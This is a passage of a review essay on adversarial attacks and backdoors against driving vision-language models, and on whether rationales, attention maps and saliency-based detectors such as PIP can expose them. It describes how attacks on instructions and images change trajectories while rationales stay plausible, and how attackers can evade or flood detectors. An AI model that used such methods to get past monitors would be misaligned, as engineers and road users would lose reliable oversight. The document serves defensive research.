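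The form of an instruction affected Alpamayo 1 more than its meaning did. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues gave the model a correctly spelled malicious instruction, the rationale barely changed, and the trajectory error fell slightly, from 0.93 metres to between 0.84 and 0.88. But even the mildest garbling they tested let the attacker change the overall rationale in 68.7 per cent of samples and the trajectory in 24.8 per cent. Longer instructions were more vulnerable, with trajectory attacks succeeding in 15.4 per cent of samples when the text had 12 tokens and 53 per cent when it had 51.

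The most important result for a monitor is that changes in the rationale were only weakly correlated with changes in the trajectory. But the four parts of the rationale changed together. If the object changed, the risk and the plan tended to change too, so the new rationale would usually make sense when read alone. Only a missing rationale or one twice as long would look odd in the log, and those changes were the hardest to produce.

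Collisions were more closely linked to changes in the trajectory than to changes in the rationale. When attacks on Alpamayo 1's overall rationale succeeded, the collision rate was 7.7 per cent, slightly lower than for the same scenes with a clean instruction. When trajectory attacks succeeded, it was 15.6 per cent, an increase of 5.8 percentage points. For Alpamayo 1.5, successful trajectory attacks raised the collision rate from zero to 10.7 per cent. A detector that flagged every change in Alpamayo 1's rationale would therefore have flagged many cases in which the car was no more likely to crash.

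The researchers ran 50 clips in closed loop in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, so each movement of the car affected what it saw next. They garbled the instruction at random once per step, with no search for the worst version. They counted a trajectory attack as successful if the car strayed at least half a metre further from the recorded path than it had with a clean instruction, for at least four steps in a row. Attacks succeeded in 72 per cent of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. With a threshold of 3 metres, about the width of a lane, the rates were 32 and 20 per cent.

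The paper gives conflicting figures for how often attacks changed the rationale in these clips. In the main text, attacks on its meaning succeeded 48 to 62 per cent of the time for Alpamayo 1 and 40 to 44 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. A table in the appendix, for what seems to be the same default setting, gives 78 to 90 per cent and 76 to 82 per cent. The path was easier to disturb than the text according to the first set of figures, but harder according to the second. Either way, the rationale often changed, but these totals don't show whether it changed in the clips where the car went wrong.

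For Alpamayo 1, Teymoorianfard and colleagues examined four clips with a collision, six in which the car left the road and one in which it entered the wrong lane. Shortly before the incident, the rationale had shifted past the threshold in five of the eleven clips, two with collisions and three in which the car left the road. The sample is far too small to give a reliable rate, and the researchers warn against interpreting the shifts as causes. The results do suggest that a monitor watching only for changes in meaning would have detected nothing before some of the failures.

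This attack has a much simpler remedy than reading the rationale, because the log contains the garbled instruction. Teymoorianfard and colleagues built a filter that converts the instruction to lower case, removes stray characters and corrects words against a small vocabulary. It reduced the success rate of attacks on the overall rationale from 83.6 to 42.8 per cent and adds almost no delay. They say it does not address attackers who adapt to it, changes to the instruction's meaning, or attacks on the camera images, so it would not stop the billboard attack.

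### Backdoors, and models that resist attacks

A backdoor is harder to find by checking the quality of a model's text, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Researchers who studied backdoors in driving models in April 2026 found that text-quality scores on clean tasks even rose in compromised models. A developer who used such scores to choose between a clean model and a compromised one might therefore choose the compromised one. Good explanations of ordinary scenes are no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

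Some triggered behaviour would be easy to detect. Bin Jahlan and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which faint reflections in the image made a driving model write very long replies, which delayed its response. A limit on the rationale's length would catch this without checking its content, but it would miss a trigger that produced a short, sensible sentence with the wrong action.

There is also evidence that VLMs can be hard to attack. VLMs fine-tuned for driving perception lost under 8 per cent of their performance on average, while conventional networks lost 33 to 74 per cent under the same attacks. This is hard to reconcile with the success rates of more than 70 per cent in the patch studies unless the kind of attack matters a great deal. Results from Kong and colleagues suggest that a VLM can resist attacks made for other systems and still be vulnerable to one designed for driving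 VLMs. Their camouflage, which was designed that way, succeeded in 54 per cent of tests on Dolphins, compared with 18 to 24 per cent for three camouflages developed for earlier vision systems.

It is less clear whether training on driving data makes a model more resistant to attack. Dolphins was the most resistant of the three models in the attack on video frames. But under CAD it lost about 23 per cent of its score, twice as much as MiniGPT-4, a general-purpose model. Even if such training does help, greater resistance would reduce the number of successful attacks without making the remaining ones easier to see in the rationale.

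### Which of the four outcomes occurred

The outcome with the most evidence is that the model describes a false scene and acts accordingly, as when it reports a clear lane in front of the lorry. The crosswalk patches often had this effect, most clearly on Dolphins, and in CAD a red light was described as green. However, Dolphins recommends an action in words and plans no trajectory. Except in the robot tests, it is an assumption that a car would have followed the advice.

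The text probably named the hazard while the action ignored it in a substantial share of the highway frames, and perhaps in many of the planning errors that Kong and colleagues caused. Both the description and the action were text in these studies, so they don't show how often a rationale would contradict a planned path.

ReasonBreak provides the evidence that a rationale can stay normal while the trajectory goes wrong. The weak correlation and the accidents without a shift in meaning both suggest this, but Teymoorianfard and colleagues do not report how many successful trajectory attacks left the text intact. Testing for the remaining outcome, a heat map that highlights the billboard, requires a different kind of experiment.

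Several results fit none of these headings because nobody examined the model's stated reasons. The transfer study scored only recommended actions, and CAD's tests on LMDrive and the robots scored only driving. None of the image-attack studies described here measured both a rationale and a planned trajectory from the same model. Alpamayo produces both, and its weights are public, so a researcher could put a patch in front of it and record both outputs. Teymoorianfard and colleagues list image attacks as future work.

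## Detecting attacks from attention and saliency maps

If an adversarial patch on a billboard drew the model's heat map towards it, an engineer or a program might notice. Experiments show that attacks do shift heat maps, and one detector using attention weights caught more than 90% of attacked photographs with few false alarms. These results are the best evidence for the claim that explanations expose manipulation. They mostly support the version of that claim in which a program uses explanation data as a signal to detect attacks, because the detector processes the weights as numbers without interpreting them as an explanation.

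### Where the heat goes

The early evidence comes from image classifiers. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, compared maps of clean and attacked images for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One attack made large changes to a few pixels. The other, projected gradient descent (PGD), changed every pixel slightly, in repeated small steps that each increased the model's error.

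The few-pixel attack pulled the saliency towards the altered pixels or, in some images, pushed it away from them. PGD spread the saliency out around the object. But when Kotyan and Vargas drew Grad-CAM maps of the same PGD images for the class the network had predicted, the highlighted area stayed roughly where it had been. The Grad-CAM map for the correct class changed a great deal, but a monitor in a car could not draw that map without already knowing the correct class. Kotyan and Vargas judged the maps by eye, so their study gives no detection rate.

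A billboard patch is closer to the few-pixel attack, since it makes strong changes in a small area. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tests a patch on OpenVLA, a VLA that controls a robot arm. When an adversarial patch was placed in the top left corner of the camera image, the model's attention shifted to the patch and largely away from the robot arm and the objects it was supposed to handle. A patch of random noise in the same corner barely changed the attention.

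The random patch makes this a better test than comparing only clean and attacked images, because it shows that OpenVLA was not reacting to just any strange square. The test does not show how the model would react to a real advertisement, which may attract its attention without being an attack. The published maps also show average attention weights, whereas a monitor has to classify each frame individually.

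Other attacks move attention away from an object. *VIP* (2025) describes an attack meant to protect privacy by hiding a chosen part of a photograph from a VLM, and the attention maps shifted away from that part. A patch that hid the stopped lorry might have a similar effect. The resulting map might look normal for an empty road, as would a rationale describing a clear lane.

### PIP: asking about a clock

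In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) use attention to detect attacks without a clean image for comparison. They ask the VLM a question unrelated to the picture, such as "Is there a clock?", and ignore the answer. A small classifier then uses the model's attention pattern while answering to determine whether the image has been attacked.

The main test model was InstructBLIP, a VLM that condenses each picture into 32 image tokens. Unlike the tokens in Alpamayo-R1, these do not correspond to squares of the picture, because each can draw on all of it. The attention weights therefore do not form a heat map that a person could read.

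The detector takes its measurements when the model generates the first word of its answer. The language model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and every head gives a weight to each of the 32 image tokens. For each layer and token, PIP keeps only the largest weight among the heads, which leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. A linear classifier, called a support vector machine, multiplies each number aₖ by a learned weight wₖ, adds the results together with a constant b, and flags the image if

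b + Σₖ wₖaₖ > 0

Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on attention patterns from 5,000 photographs in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and from an attacked copy of each. They made the copies using PGD with the common bound of 8/255, to push the language model's output away from the right answer.

The researchers chose a yes/no question after comparing attention patterns for 1,000 questions of each of three types. Yes/no questions produced more regular patterns across clean images than questions about numbers or other matters, which makes a disturbance easier to detect. In one middle layer, clean and attacked images differed visibly at the 27th and 28th image tokens. A simple classifier that used only two of the 1,024 numbers caught 90 per cent of attacked images but also flagged 15 per cent of clean ones.

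The full detector did much better. The table gives results for test sets with ten clean images for every attacked one. The last column is calculated from the reported recall and precision.

| Test photographs | What the attacker targeted | Recall | Precision | Clean images flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Output of the language model, as in training | 95.0% | 90.5% | 10 |
| COCO | Vision encoder | 100% | 50.0% | 100 |
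| ImageNet | Output of the language model | 95.0% | 48.7% | 100 |
| ImageNet | Vision encoder | 100% | 50.0% | 100 |

An attack on the vision encoder requires less access, because developers often build VLMs around a publicly available encoder. PIP detected every such attack, although it had not been trained on any. It had also not been trained on ImageNet, another large collection of photographs.

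### Why half the alarms were false

Precision depends on how common attacks are. If a test set has A attacked and C clean images, and the detector has recall r and false alarm rate f, then

precision = rA / (rA + fC)

If a detector catches 95 of 100 attacked images and falsely flags 1 per cent of 1,000 clean ones, its precision is 95 / (95 + 10), or about 90 per cent. At a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, a detector that catches every attack has a precision of 100 / (100 + 100), or 50 per cent. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, that same detector would have a precision of 91 per cent. Attacks on real roads would be far rarer than one frame in eleven, which would lower the precision further.

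Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher false alarm rate on COCO to the mismatch between the attacks used in training and those used in the test. This cannot be right if both tests used the same classifier and the same clean photographs. Whether PIP flags a clean photograph depends only on that photograph and the classifier, so changing the attack used on other photographs in the test cannot change the false alarm rate.

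The paper's other results also suggest that the false alarm rate rose tenfold because the photographs changed, rather than the attack. On COCO, the classifier flagged 10 clean images per 1,000 with a different attack algorithm and with weaker or stronger noise. On ImageNet, it flagged 100 per 1,000 for every attack tested. The COCO results for attacks on the vision encoder are identical to the ImageNet results in every figure, so the paper may have printed the ImageNet results twice.

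In a car, a new city or the first snow of the year might cause more false alarms, though an attacker's switch to an unfamiliar method would not. COCO and ImageNet are both collections of ordinary photographs, and they are arguably more alike than a motorway at noon and the same motorway on a wet night.

To reduce false alarms, Zhang and colleagues added two more irrelevant questions, "Is this in the United States?" and "Is this photo an action shot?", each with its own classifier. On ImageNet, they flagged an image only if all three classifiers agreed. This cut the false alarm rate from 10 to 5.7 per cent but also reduced recall for attacks on the language model's output from 93.8 to 90.3 per cent. On COCO, they required two of the three to agree, and the false alarm rate was 1.2 per cent for both kinds of attack. They present this as a large improvement on the 10 per cent they report for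 encoder attacks. If the true rate before adding the questions was 1 per cent, the questions did not reduce false alarms on COCO.

Recall rose with the strength of the attack. With a bound of 2/255, a quarter of the strength used in training, PIP detected 38 per cent of attacked images. It detected 83 per cent at 4/255 and nearly 99 per cent at 16/255. These figures include any attacks that failed to change the model's answer. A monitor doesn't need to detect failed attacks, so the low figure at 2/255 may understate PIP's usefulness.

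The method also worked on six other versions of InstructBLIP and its predecessor BLIP-2, with recall between 92 and 98 per cent and false alarm rates between about 1 and 5 per cent. Each model needed its own classifier because models differ in their number of layers and attention patterns. Zhang and colleagues also tested PIP on 200 images that other researchers had attacked without access to InstructBLIP. It caught at least 98 per cent of them on all four models tested, with false alarm rates of 4 to 11 per cent. This is strong evidence that attacks on photographs detectably change a model's attention, even when the attacker prepared them for a different model.

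### A retest on a newer model

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) independently tests PIP on a more recent VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with newer attacks. The paper's own detector, SAEgis, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent the model's internal state with a few active features from a large set, here 64 out of 32,768. The researchers find the 256 features that become more active on attacked images than on clean ones, and SAEgis flags an image if too many of them are active at once.

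They also tested a simpler detector that compares a model's internal state with the average state for clean and for attacked images. They set the thresholds of all three detectors to flag about 2 per cent of a sample of clean images. The next table gives averages over test sets of 100 clean and 100 attacked images. In these results, SAEgis and the simpler detector each combine several layers.

| Detector | Recall, familiar kind of image | Precision, familiar kind of image | Recall, new kind of image | Precision, new kind of image |
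|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP (attention weights) | 92.4% | 97.8% | 70.4% | 96.8% |
| SAEgis (sparse features) | 97.0% | 97.7% | 96.2% | 93.1% |
| Comparison of internal states | 98.6% | 97.6% | 99.9% | 71.4% |

On familiar kinds of image, PIP did about as well as originally reported. Its recall was lowest when it was trained on medical images and tested on a set of ordinary photographs, where it caught between 28 and 48 per cent of attacks. When it was trained on ordinary photographs and tested on medical images, it caught between 83 and 90 per cent. Unfamiliar attacks reduced recall by an average of 7.5 percentage points, less than unfamiliar kinds of image did.

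In this test, the new images mainly made PIP miss attacks, whereas the move from COCO to ImageNet had mainly produced false alarms. A change of images can apparently shift the scores in either direction, so a developer who checked only the false alarm rate in a new city might not notice that the detector had stopped catching most attacks.

These results also show that attention has no special advantage for detecting attacks. The other two detectors read the model's internal state, which would not serve as an explanation for a driver, and both caught more attacks than PIP. PIP had the highest average precision on new kinds of image, though. In one of those tests, the simple comparison caught nearly every attack because it also flagged about 95 of 100 clean photographs.

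Neither study of PIP tested it on driving models, adversarial patches or video, and a search found no tests of other attention-based detectors on driving models. *VALD* (2026) reports that defences for VLMs have mostly dealt with jailbreaks, which make a model produce content it should refuse, and less with attacks that make a model misread an image. This may partly explain the lack of tests.

PIP might be harder to apply in a car. In InstructBLIP, a disturbance anywhere in the picture can affect all 32 image tokens, but in Alpamayo-R1 a distant billboard might affect only one of many, so the attention pattern on a question about a clock might hardly change. However, in the OpenVLA maps a patch can receive far more attention than its size would suggest, which would make it easier to detect than faint noise.

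Even if PIP were successfully adapted to driving, it would not show why the car chose its path, because its attention weights come from a separate run in which the model is asked an irrelevant question. It would alert an engineer to a possible attack to investigate.

### Detectors that inspect only the camera images

Two detectors from 2026 were tested on driving scenes, but neither uses the driving model's attention. They are a useful baseline for how much a monitor can detect without explainability methods.

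In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated three attacks in CARLA on Transfuser and Interfuser, two driving systems that output controls but no text. The attacks were sound waves that blur the camera image, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips to it, and faint pixel noise designed to produce ghost objects. When every frame was blurred, Transfuser's driving score fell from 100 to 0.13.

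The detector is a separate network with 1.1 million parameters. It receives images from the left, centre and right cameras at two successive moments. One set of attention layers compares the three partly overlapping views, and another compares the two moments. Because the detector is separate from the driving system, its attention weights do not show what the driving system attended to.

The detector correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, including 1,780 clean ones, on a route not used in training, but the test used the same three attacks it had been trained on. Two methods trained only on clean images identified the blur perfectly but did no better than chance on the ghost objects. CyberDet, an older detector built on a standard image-recognition network, reached 98.1 per cent after training on the attacks. Training on examples of the attacks seems to have mattered much more than using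 attention layers.

AD² would probably miss an adversarial patch printed on a billboard. Sahu and colleagues designed it to find inconsistencies between cameras or over time, such as a strip that interference adds to one image. Because a printed patch is a physical object, it appears in the right place in every overlapping view and grows steadily as the car approaches, so it may not cause either kind of inconsistency.

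*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for driving VLMs that looks for patches. It divides a camera image into blocks, reconstructs each block with a small network, and measures the errors. Large errors concentrated in one area suggest a patch, and errors spread over the whole image suggest noise. If the detector finds a patch, the system covers it in grey before passing the image to the VLM. If it finds noise, the system may add words to the VLM's instruction that are meant to correct its reading of the scene.

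On APRICOT, a set of over 1,000 photographs of real printed patches, the detector flagged 85.6 per cent of the images as attacked. The reported accuracy and F1-score, which combines precision and recall, are consistent only if the test contained no clean images. The 85.6 per cent is therefore the recall, and the test does not measure the false alarm rate.

The test on driving scenes did include clean images, and the detector reached an AUC of 79.9 per cent. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Peng and colleagues attribute the false detections mainly to the weakest attacks, which hardly harmed the driving VLM and sometimes improved its answers. The whole system raised Dolphins' average score on traffic-sign questions from 52.5 to 56.3 across five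 levels of patch attack, from none to severe.

These results are much weaker than PIP's on photographs. That may be because driving scenes are harder, and the images and attacks differed too much to show that attention is the better signal. PIP's 95 per cent recall on COCO is therefore a poor guide to how well it would perform on driving scenes.

### What reading the model can add

A detector that inspects only the image can detect unusual content, but it cannot determine whether that content affected the driving model. Suppose the billboard carries a patch designed to attack another manufacturer's model, and the patch has no effect on this car's model. NutVLM's detector might still raise an alarm, because the printed pattern is hard to reconstruct. A map of the driving model's attention could in principle show that the patch had attracted no attention and that the car could carry on.

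A backdoor trigger that looks normal is more dangerous than an anomaly that doesn't affect driving. A logo used as a trigger may be easy to reconstruct, in which case a detector that looks for poorly reconstructed parts of the image would miss it. If the trigger changes the trajectory, the driving model's internal activations must change too. Attention might reveal that change, but none of the attention studies described here tested a backdoor.

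A detector can also use a model's outputs instead of its attention weights. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use a CLIP model to measure how closely an image matches a fixed set of general descriptions. They summarise the matches in 43 numbers, including how much the matches change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. The method resembles PIP's use of an irrelevant question. On CIFAR-10, with a separate detector trained for each attack, the AUC was mostly between 98 and 100 per cent. When the detector was trained only on PGD and tested on four other attacks, the AUC was between 90 and 98 per cent.

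Unlike a plain alarm, a saliency map can show where in the image an attack may be. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses this in a defence for robots. The system first checks whether the camera's view of the robot agrees with the position reported by the robot's own sensors. If the disagreement exceeds a set threshold, the system computes a saliency map of it, using gradients averaged over several noisy copies of the image. It then hides the highest-scoring image tokens from the vision encoder until the disagreement falls below the threshold or it reaches its limit on hidden tokens.

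The map highlights both the patch and the robot, because the robot's appearance legitimately affects the comparison. The system uses sensor data to work out where the robot should appear, then removes it from the map. Otherwise, the defence could hide the robot arm from its own controller. A saliency map for a driving model could have the same problem. An adversarial billboard and a real lorry may both have influenced the planned path, and hiding the lorry would be disastrous.

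This defence detects a problem by comparison with an independent sensor and uses the saliency map only to help find the cause. The map explains the disagreement score, not the robot's action. This requires much less of the map than PIP does. The map must point to the right place, but it doesn't have to look different from the maps of thousands of clean frames, because it is needed only after the comparison has found a problem.

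NutVLM also locates patches, using only reconstruction errors. Saliency would therefore be most useful for a patch that looks ordinary but strongly influences the model. OpenVLA's attention to its patch suggests that saliency could reveal one, although that patch was an optimised pattern and probably looked strange too.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Nearly all of these detection rates come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Sahu and colleagues state this assumption and argue that adapting to AD² would require very precise control of sound or electromagnetic signals, which is hard in a noisy street. Someone designing a patch on a computer does not face that obstacle until the patch is printed. PIP's tests varied the attack algorithm, its strength and its target, but none of the attacks was designed to keep the attention pattern normal.

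Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested attackers who took the detector into account, and its AUC on CIFAR-10 was between 77 and 82 per cent. It was about 99 per cent in their ordinary tests, but those used a somewhat different set-up, so the attackers' knowledge may not explain the whole difference. The detector still did better than guessing and better than four simpler detectors under the same conditions.

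Neither the *PIP* paper nor its retest on Qwen2.5-VL reports a comparable figure. The closest evidence is still *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), in which attackers with full access defeated both an image classifier and its heat map.

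## How far a saliency map can depart from what the model used

A detector such as PIP can use attention weights that explain nothing, as long as attacks change them in a consistent way. An engineer who uses a heat map to investigate a crash needs it to highlight the regions that influenced the trajectory (premise 3), and the attacker must not be able to keep it looking normal easily (premise 4). Most tests of these premises used image classifiers. They showed that some popular maps hardly depend on the model, and that an attacker who controls the pixels can change what many of the others highlight.

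### Maps that barely depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that don't require knowing the correct map. In the first, the tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redraws the map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks like the trained network's, the map cannot be showing what the training taught. In the second, the tester trains a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95 per cent of them, then compares its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

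Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without any model. A backdoor exists only in the weights, so a map that doesn't depend on the weights cannot reveal it. In the lorry scene, guided backpropagation might therefore draw the same outline of the lorry for a sound model, an untrained one and one with a backdoor.

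Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After several blocks of layers had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still recognisable in the map, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, had lost almost all relation to the original. Someone looking at a map without signs could have missed the difference, and Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging maps by eye.

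Failing the first test may not be conclusive, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. The researchers combined several objects in one image and trained models to label only one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, and the maps highlighted the object that determined the label. One possible reason is that the labelled object in an ordinary photograph often also has the strongest outlines, so a faithful map and an edge map can look alike.

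Passing the test also proves little, because a program that used the weights as the seed for a random pattern would pass, and its maps would be worthless. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its image classifier's maps changed greatly when the weights were made random, but it goes too far in taking this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can still rule a method out, and it takes little enough computation to run on a driving model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) has extended both tests to networks that locate objects in images.

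### Attention weights and deletion tests

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights count as an explanation. In their favour, the weights are part of the computation, and a token with a weight of zero contributes nothing directly at that step. But the weight is only half of the contribution. An attention head outputs

Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

where aᵢ is the weight on token i and vᵢ is the information taken from it. Suppose, with invented figures and single numbers for vᵢ, that the billboard has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, while the lorry has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 3. The map highlights the billboard, yet the lorry contributes 0.6 to the output and the billboard 0.08. Later layers add another difficulty. By then the token at the billboard's position also contains information from other parts of the image, so a weight on that token is not simply a weight on the billboard.

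Attention can also look convincing when the model is wrong. *Attribution-Guided Multi-Object Hallucination and Bias Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Samyoun, Xiao and Du) reports that VLMs sometimes name objects that are not in the picture, and that the attention for these objects can be nearly indistinguishable from the attention for real ones. If an attack made a driving model describe a lorry that wasn't there, the attention map for the word "lorry" might not reveal the error.

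A deletion test checks a map against the model's behaviour. The tester removes regions in the order the map ranks them and records how quickly the output changes. If the map is faithful, the output should change faster than when the tester removes regions at random. As with Shapley values, the choice of replacement matters, because a driving model has probably never been trained on images of a road with a grey rectangle on it, and the rectangle itself may change the output.

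Deletion can also miss redundant evidence. Suppose the lorry and a warning triangle behind it are each enough to make the car stop. Deleting either one leaves the path unchanged, although the model used both. Shapley values handle this case better because they also count what each object adds when the other is absent, so each would receive half of the credit.

### Removing objects from road scenes

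PixelSHAP applies Shapley values to whole objects. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) introduced it for VLMs in general, and Goldshmidt (2025), in *Understanding what Vision-Language Models See in Traffic*, tested it on road scenes. A separate program finds the vehicles, pedestrians and signs in an image. PixelSHAP then covers up different combinations of them and measures how much the VLM's written answer changes.

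The test used 250 traffic images and four general-purpose VLMs. For each image, annotators picked an object at random and wrote a question that could be answered only by looking at that object. PixelSHAP ranked the object first in 64.7 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 63.8 for GPT-4o, 55.8 for Llama 3.2 Vision and 48.9 for LLaVA-1.5. Always choosing the largest object would have been right in 38.4 per cent of cases.

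This score measures plausibility, since the standard is what a person would expect the model to look at. If a VLM answered a question about a cyclist by looking at a parked car, a faithful attribution would rank the car first and be scored as a miss. *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* therefore does not show how many of the misses were the method's errors and how many were the VLM's. The method takes 35 to 65 seconds per image, long enough for a car at 85 km/h to travel roughly 0.8 to 1.5 kilometres, and Goldshmidt recommends it for offline analysis.

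In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) applied object removal to Alpamayo 1, a model that plans a path. They used an image generator to erase one object at a time from 210 front-camera images in the nuScenes dataset, filling the gap with realistic background rather than a grey rectangle. They then measured how far the average planned path moved.

The average effects look sensible. Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres, a truck by 0.51, a traffic light by 0.48, a pedestrian by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Removing a red light moved it by 0.76 metres and a green one by 0.23. The results in individual scenes were stranger, with a tennis racket having the largest effect in one scene and a pedestrian who had already crossed ranking above one who was stepping into the car's way in another.

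The rankings were also unstable. When Panda and colleagues repeated the test with other random seeds, only 39.7 per cent of the objects in the top three stayed there. (The paper's text gives 14.6 per cent, but its table lists that as the share that kept their exact rank.) The scenes contained about 15 objects on average, so a random ranking would keep roughly a fifth of the top three from one run to the next. The real rankings were more stable than that, but not stable enough to identify the cause of a manoeuvre from a single frame. Alpamayo generates its paths partly at random, which may account for some of the instability. Redundancy may account for more. The researchers point out that a pedestrian on a crosswalk and two red lights all give the model a reason to stop.

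They also looked inside the model, at the last token before the trajectory decoder takes over. In 16.9 per cent of removals, which they call silent, this token changed less than the median while the accuracy of the path changed more than the median. If the two measures were unrelated, a quarter of removals would be silent, so the token does carry some information about the path. Silent cases are still to be expected, because Alpamayo's decoder can draw on the stored states of all the tokens. A saliency map drawn from the last token alone could therefore miss an influence that reached the path through other tokens.

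This evidence has two weaknesses. The model received one still image with all the other cameras blanked out, so it was working under unusual conditions. The paper also reports negative values for a distance that cannot be negative, which casts some doubt on its internal measurements.

Neither method would have found the adversarial billboard automatically unless the object detector had recognised it. The categories that Panda and colleagues list include umbrellas and fire hydrants but no billboards. An undetected patch would have stayed in every edited image, so nobody would have measured its influence. An engineer who already suspected the billboard could outline it by hand, erase it and run the model again several times. If the car then stopped for the lorry in most runs, that would be strong evidence that the billboard had kept it from stopping, and more direct evidence than any heat map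 provides. This would be true even if the billboard carried only an innocent-looking logo that triggered a backdoor.

### Why a map can move while the output stays

Even a map that measures exactly what it claims to measure can change abruptly. Suppose a model has two inputs and computes

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2 sin(100x₂)/100

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.02 sin(100x₂) has gradient (1, 2 cos(100x₂)). At x₂ = 0 the slopes are 1 and 2, so a gradient map ranks x₂ first. Moving x₂ to 0.0157 raises the output by only 0.02, but the slope for x₂ falls from 2 to almost 0, and the map now ranks x₁ first. If x₂ were a pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, this would be a change of 4 steps out of 255, half the bound that researchers often use for attacks.

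The map shows the gradients correctly in both cases. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou defend saliency methods on this ground in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They argue that if the map differs greatly between two similar images, the network is fragile, not the method.

The defence is sound, but it does not help an engineer who wants to know what the output depended on. Changing x₂ can never change f by more than 0.04, while moving x₁ from 0 to 1 changes f by 1, so the first map ranks the less important input first. Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) would avoid this mistake. At (1, 0) they give x₁ a share of 1 and x₂ a share of 0, and at (1, 0.0157) the shares are 1 and 0.02.

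Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe the same effect geometrically. All the images for which a network gives the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. On a flat surface, the gradient points the same way everywhere. On a sharply curved one, a short step along the surface turns the gradient while the output stays constant. They prove, for networks without sharp kinks, that

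‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λmax| · d(p, p₀)

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, p and p₀ are two images with the same output, d is the distance between them along the surface, and λmax is the strongest curvature nearby. In the two-input example, the lines of equal output ripple tightly. Lowering x₁ by 0.02 while moving x₂ to 0.0157 follows one of these lines, so f stays the same but the top-ranked input changes. Two images that look alike can also be far apart along a strongly curved surface, which loosens the bound further.

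Real networks behave in a similar way. Ghorbani and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this, using 512 photographs that a classifier had labelled correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps, which shifted the areas the maps highlighted without changing the labels. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it.

Their control, which matters more for a monitor, added purely random noise of the same size, and fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Because this happened without an attacker, a monitor that compared individual pixels would have trouble satisfying premise 2. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, which suggests comparing larger regions instead.

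### Attackers who choose the map

Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose what a saliency map shows, not just disturb it. With full access to the classifier, they made a barely noticeable change to a photograph of a dog so that its map resembled the map for a photograph of a cat. This worked for all six explanation methods they tried, with 100 images for each. The predicted label never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. The six methods included the plain gradient, which passes the randomisation tests, so a method can pass those tests and still be open to manipulation.

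These attackers changed the map while keeping the output the same. The billboard attacker wants to change the trajectory while keeping the map normal, so this evidence on premise 4 is indirect. The attacks do show that map and output are only loosely connected. Ghorbani and colleagues add that the pixel changes that disturb a map most can be perpendicular to those that disturb the prediction most, which gives an attacker room to change one without disrupting the other. An attacker could also disturb the map to set off false alarms until the operator switched the monitor off.

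Two papers from 2026 extend these findings to newer models. In a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Babadi and Karimipour redirected the maps of three CLIP models on three collections of photographs and report that the predictions stayed the same. The overlap between the highest-scoring squares before and after the attack ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, where 1 means no change. If both sets were the same size, between 62 and 93 per cent of the top squares remained in the top set, so many of the maps changed only partly. Images altered to attack one CLIP model also shifted the maps of the other two, though usually by less.

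The evidence that the predictions stayed the same is weaker than it seems. No probability changed by more than 0.004, but ordinary attacks in the same paper changed the predicted label while moving no probability by more than 0.0014. The researchers also report the label for two example images, and it stayed the same in both. Some of the change in the maps may be a side effect of altering the image at all. A version of the attack that did not target the map lowered the overlap more than the full attack did (to 0.72 rather than 0.79), although the paper's text claims the opposite.

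The paper also contains some support for premise 1. In all eight comparisons, ordinary attacks on the prediction changed the saliency map more than the attack designed to change it. However, the ordinary attacks were allowed perturbations 32 times as large, and a person would have seen changes of that size.

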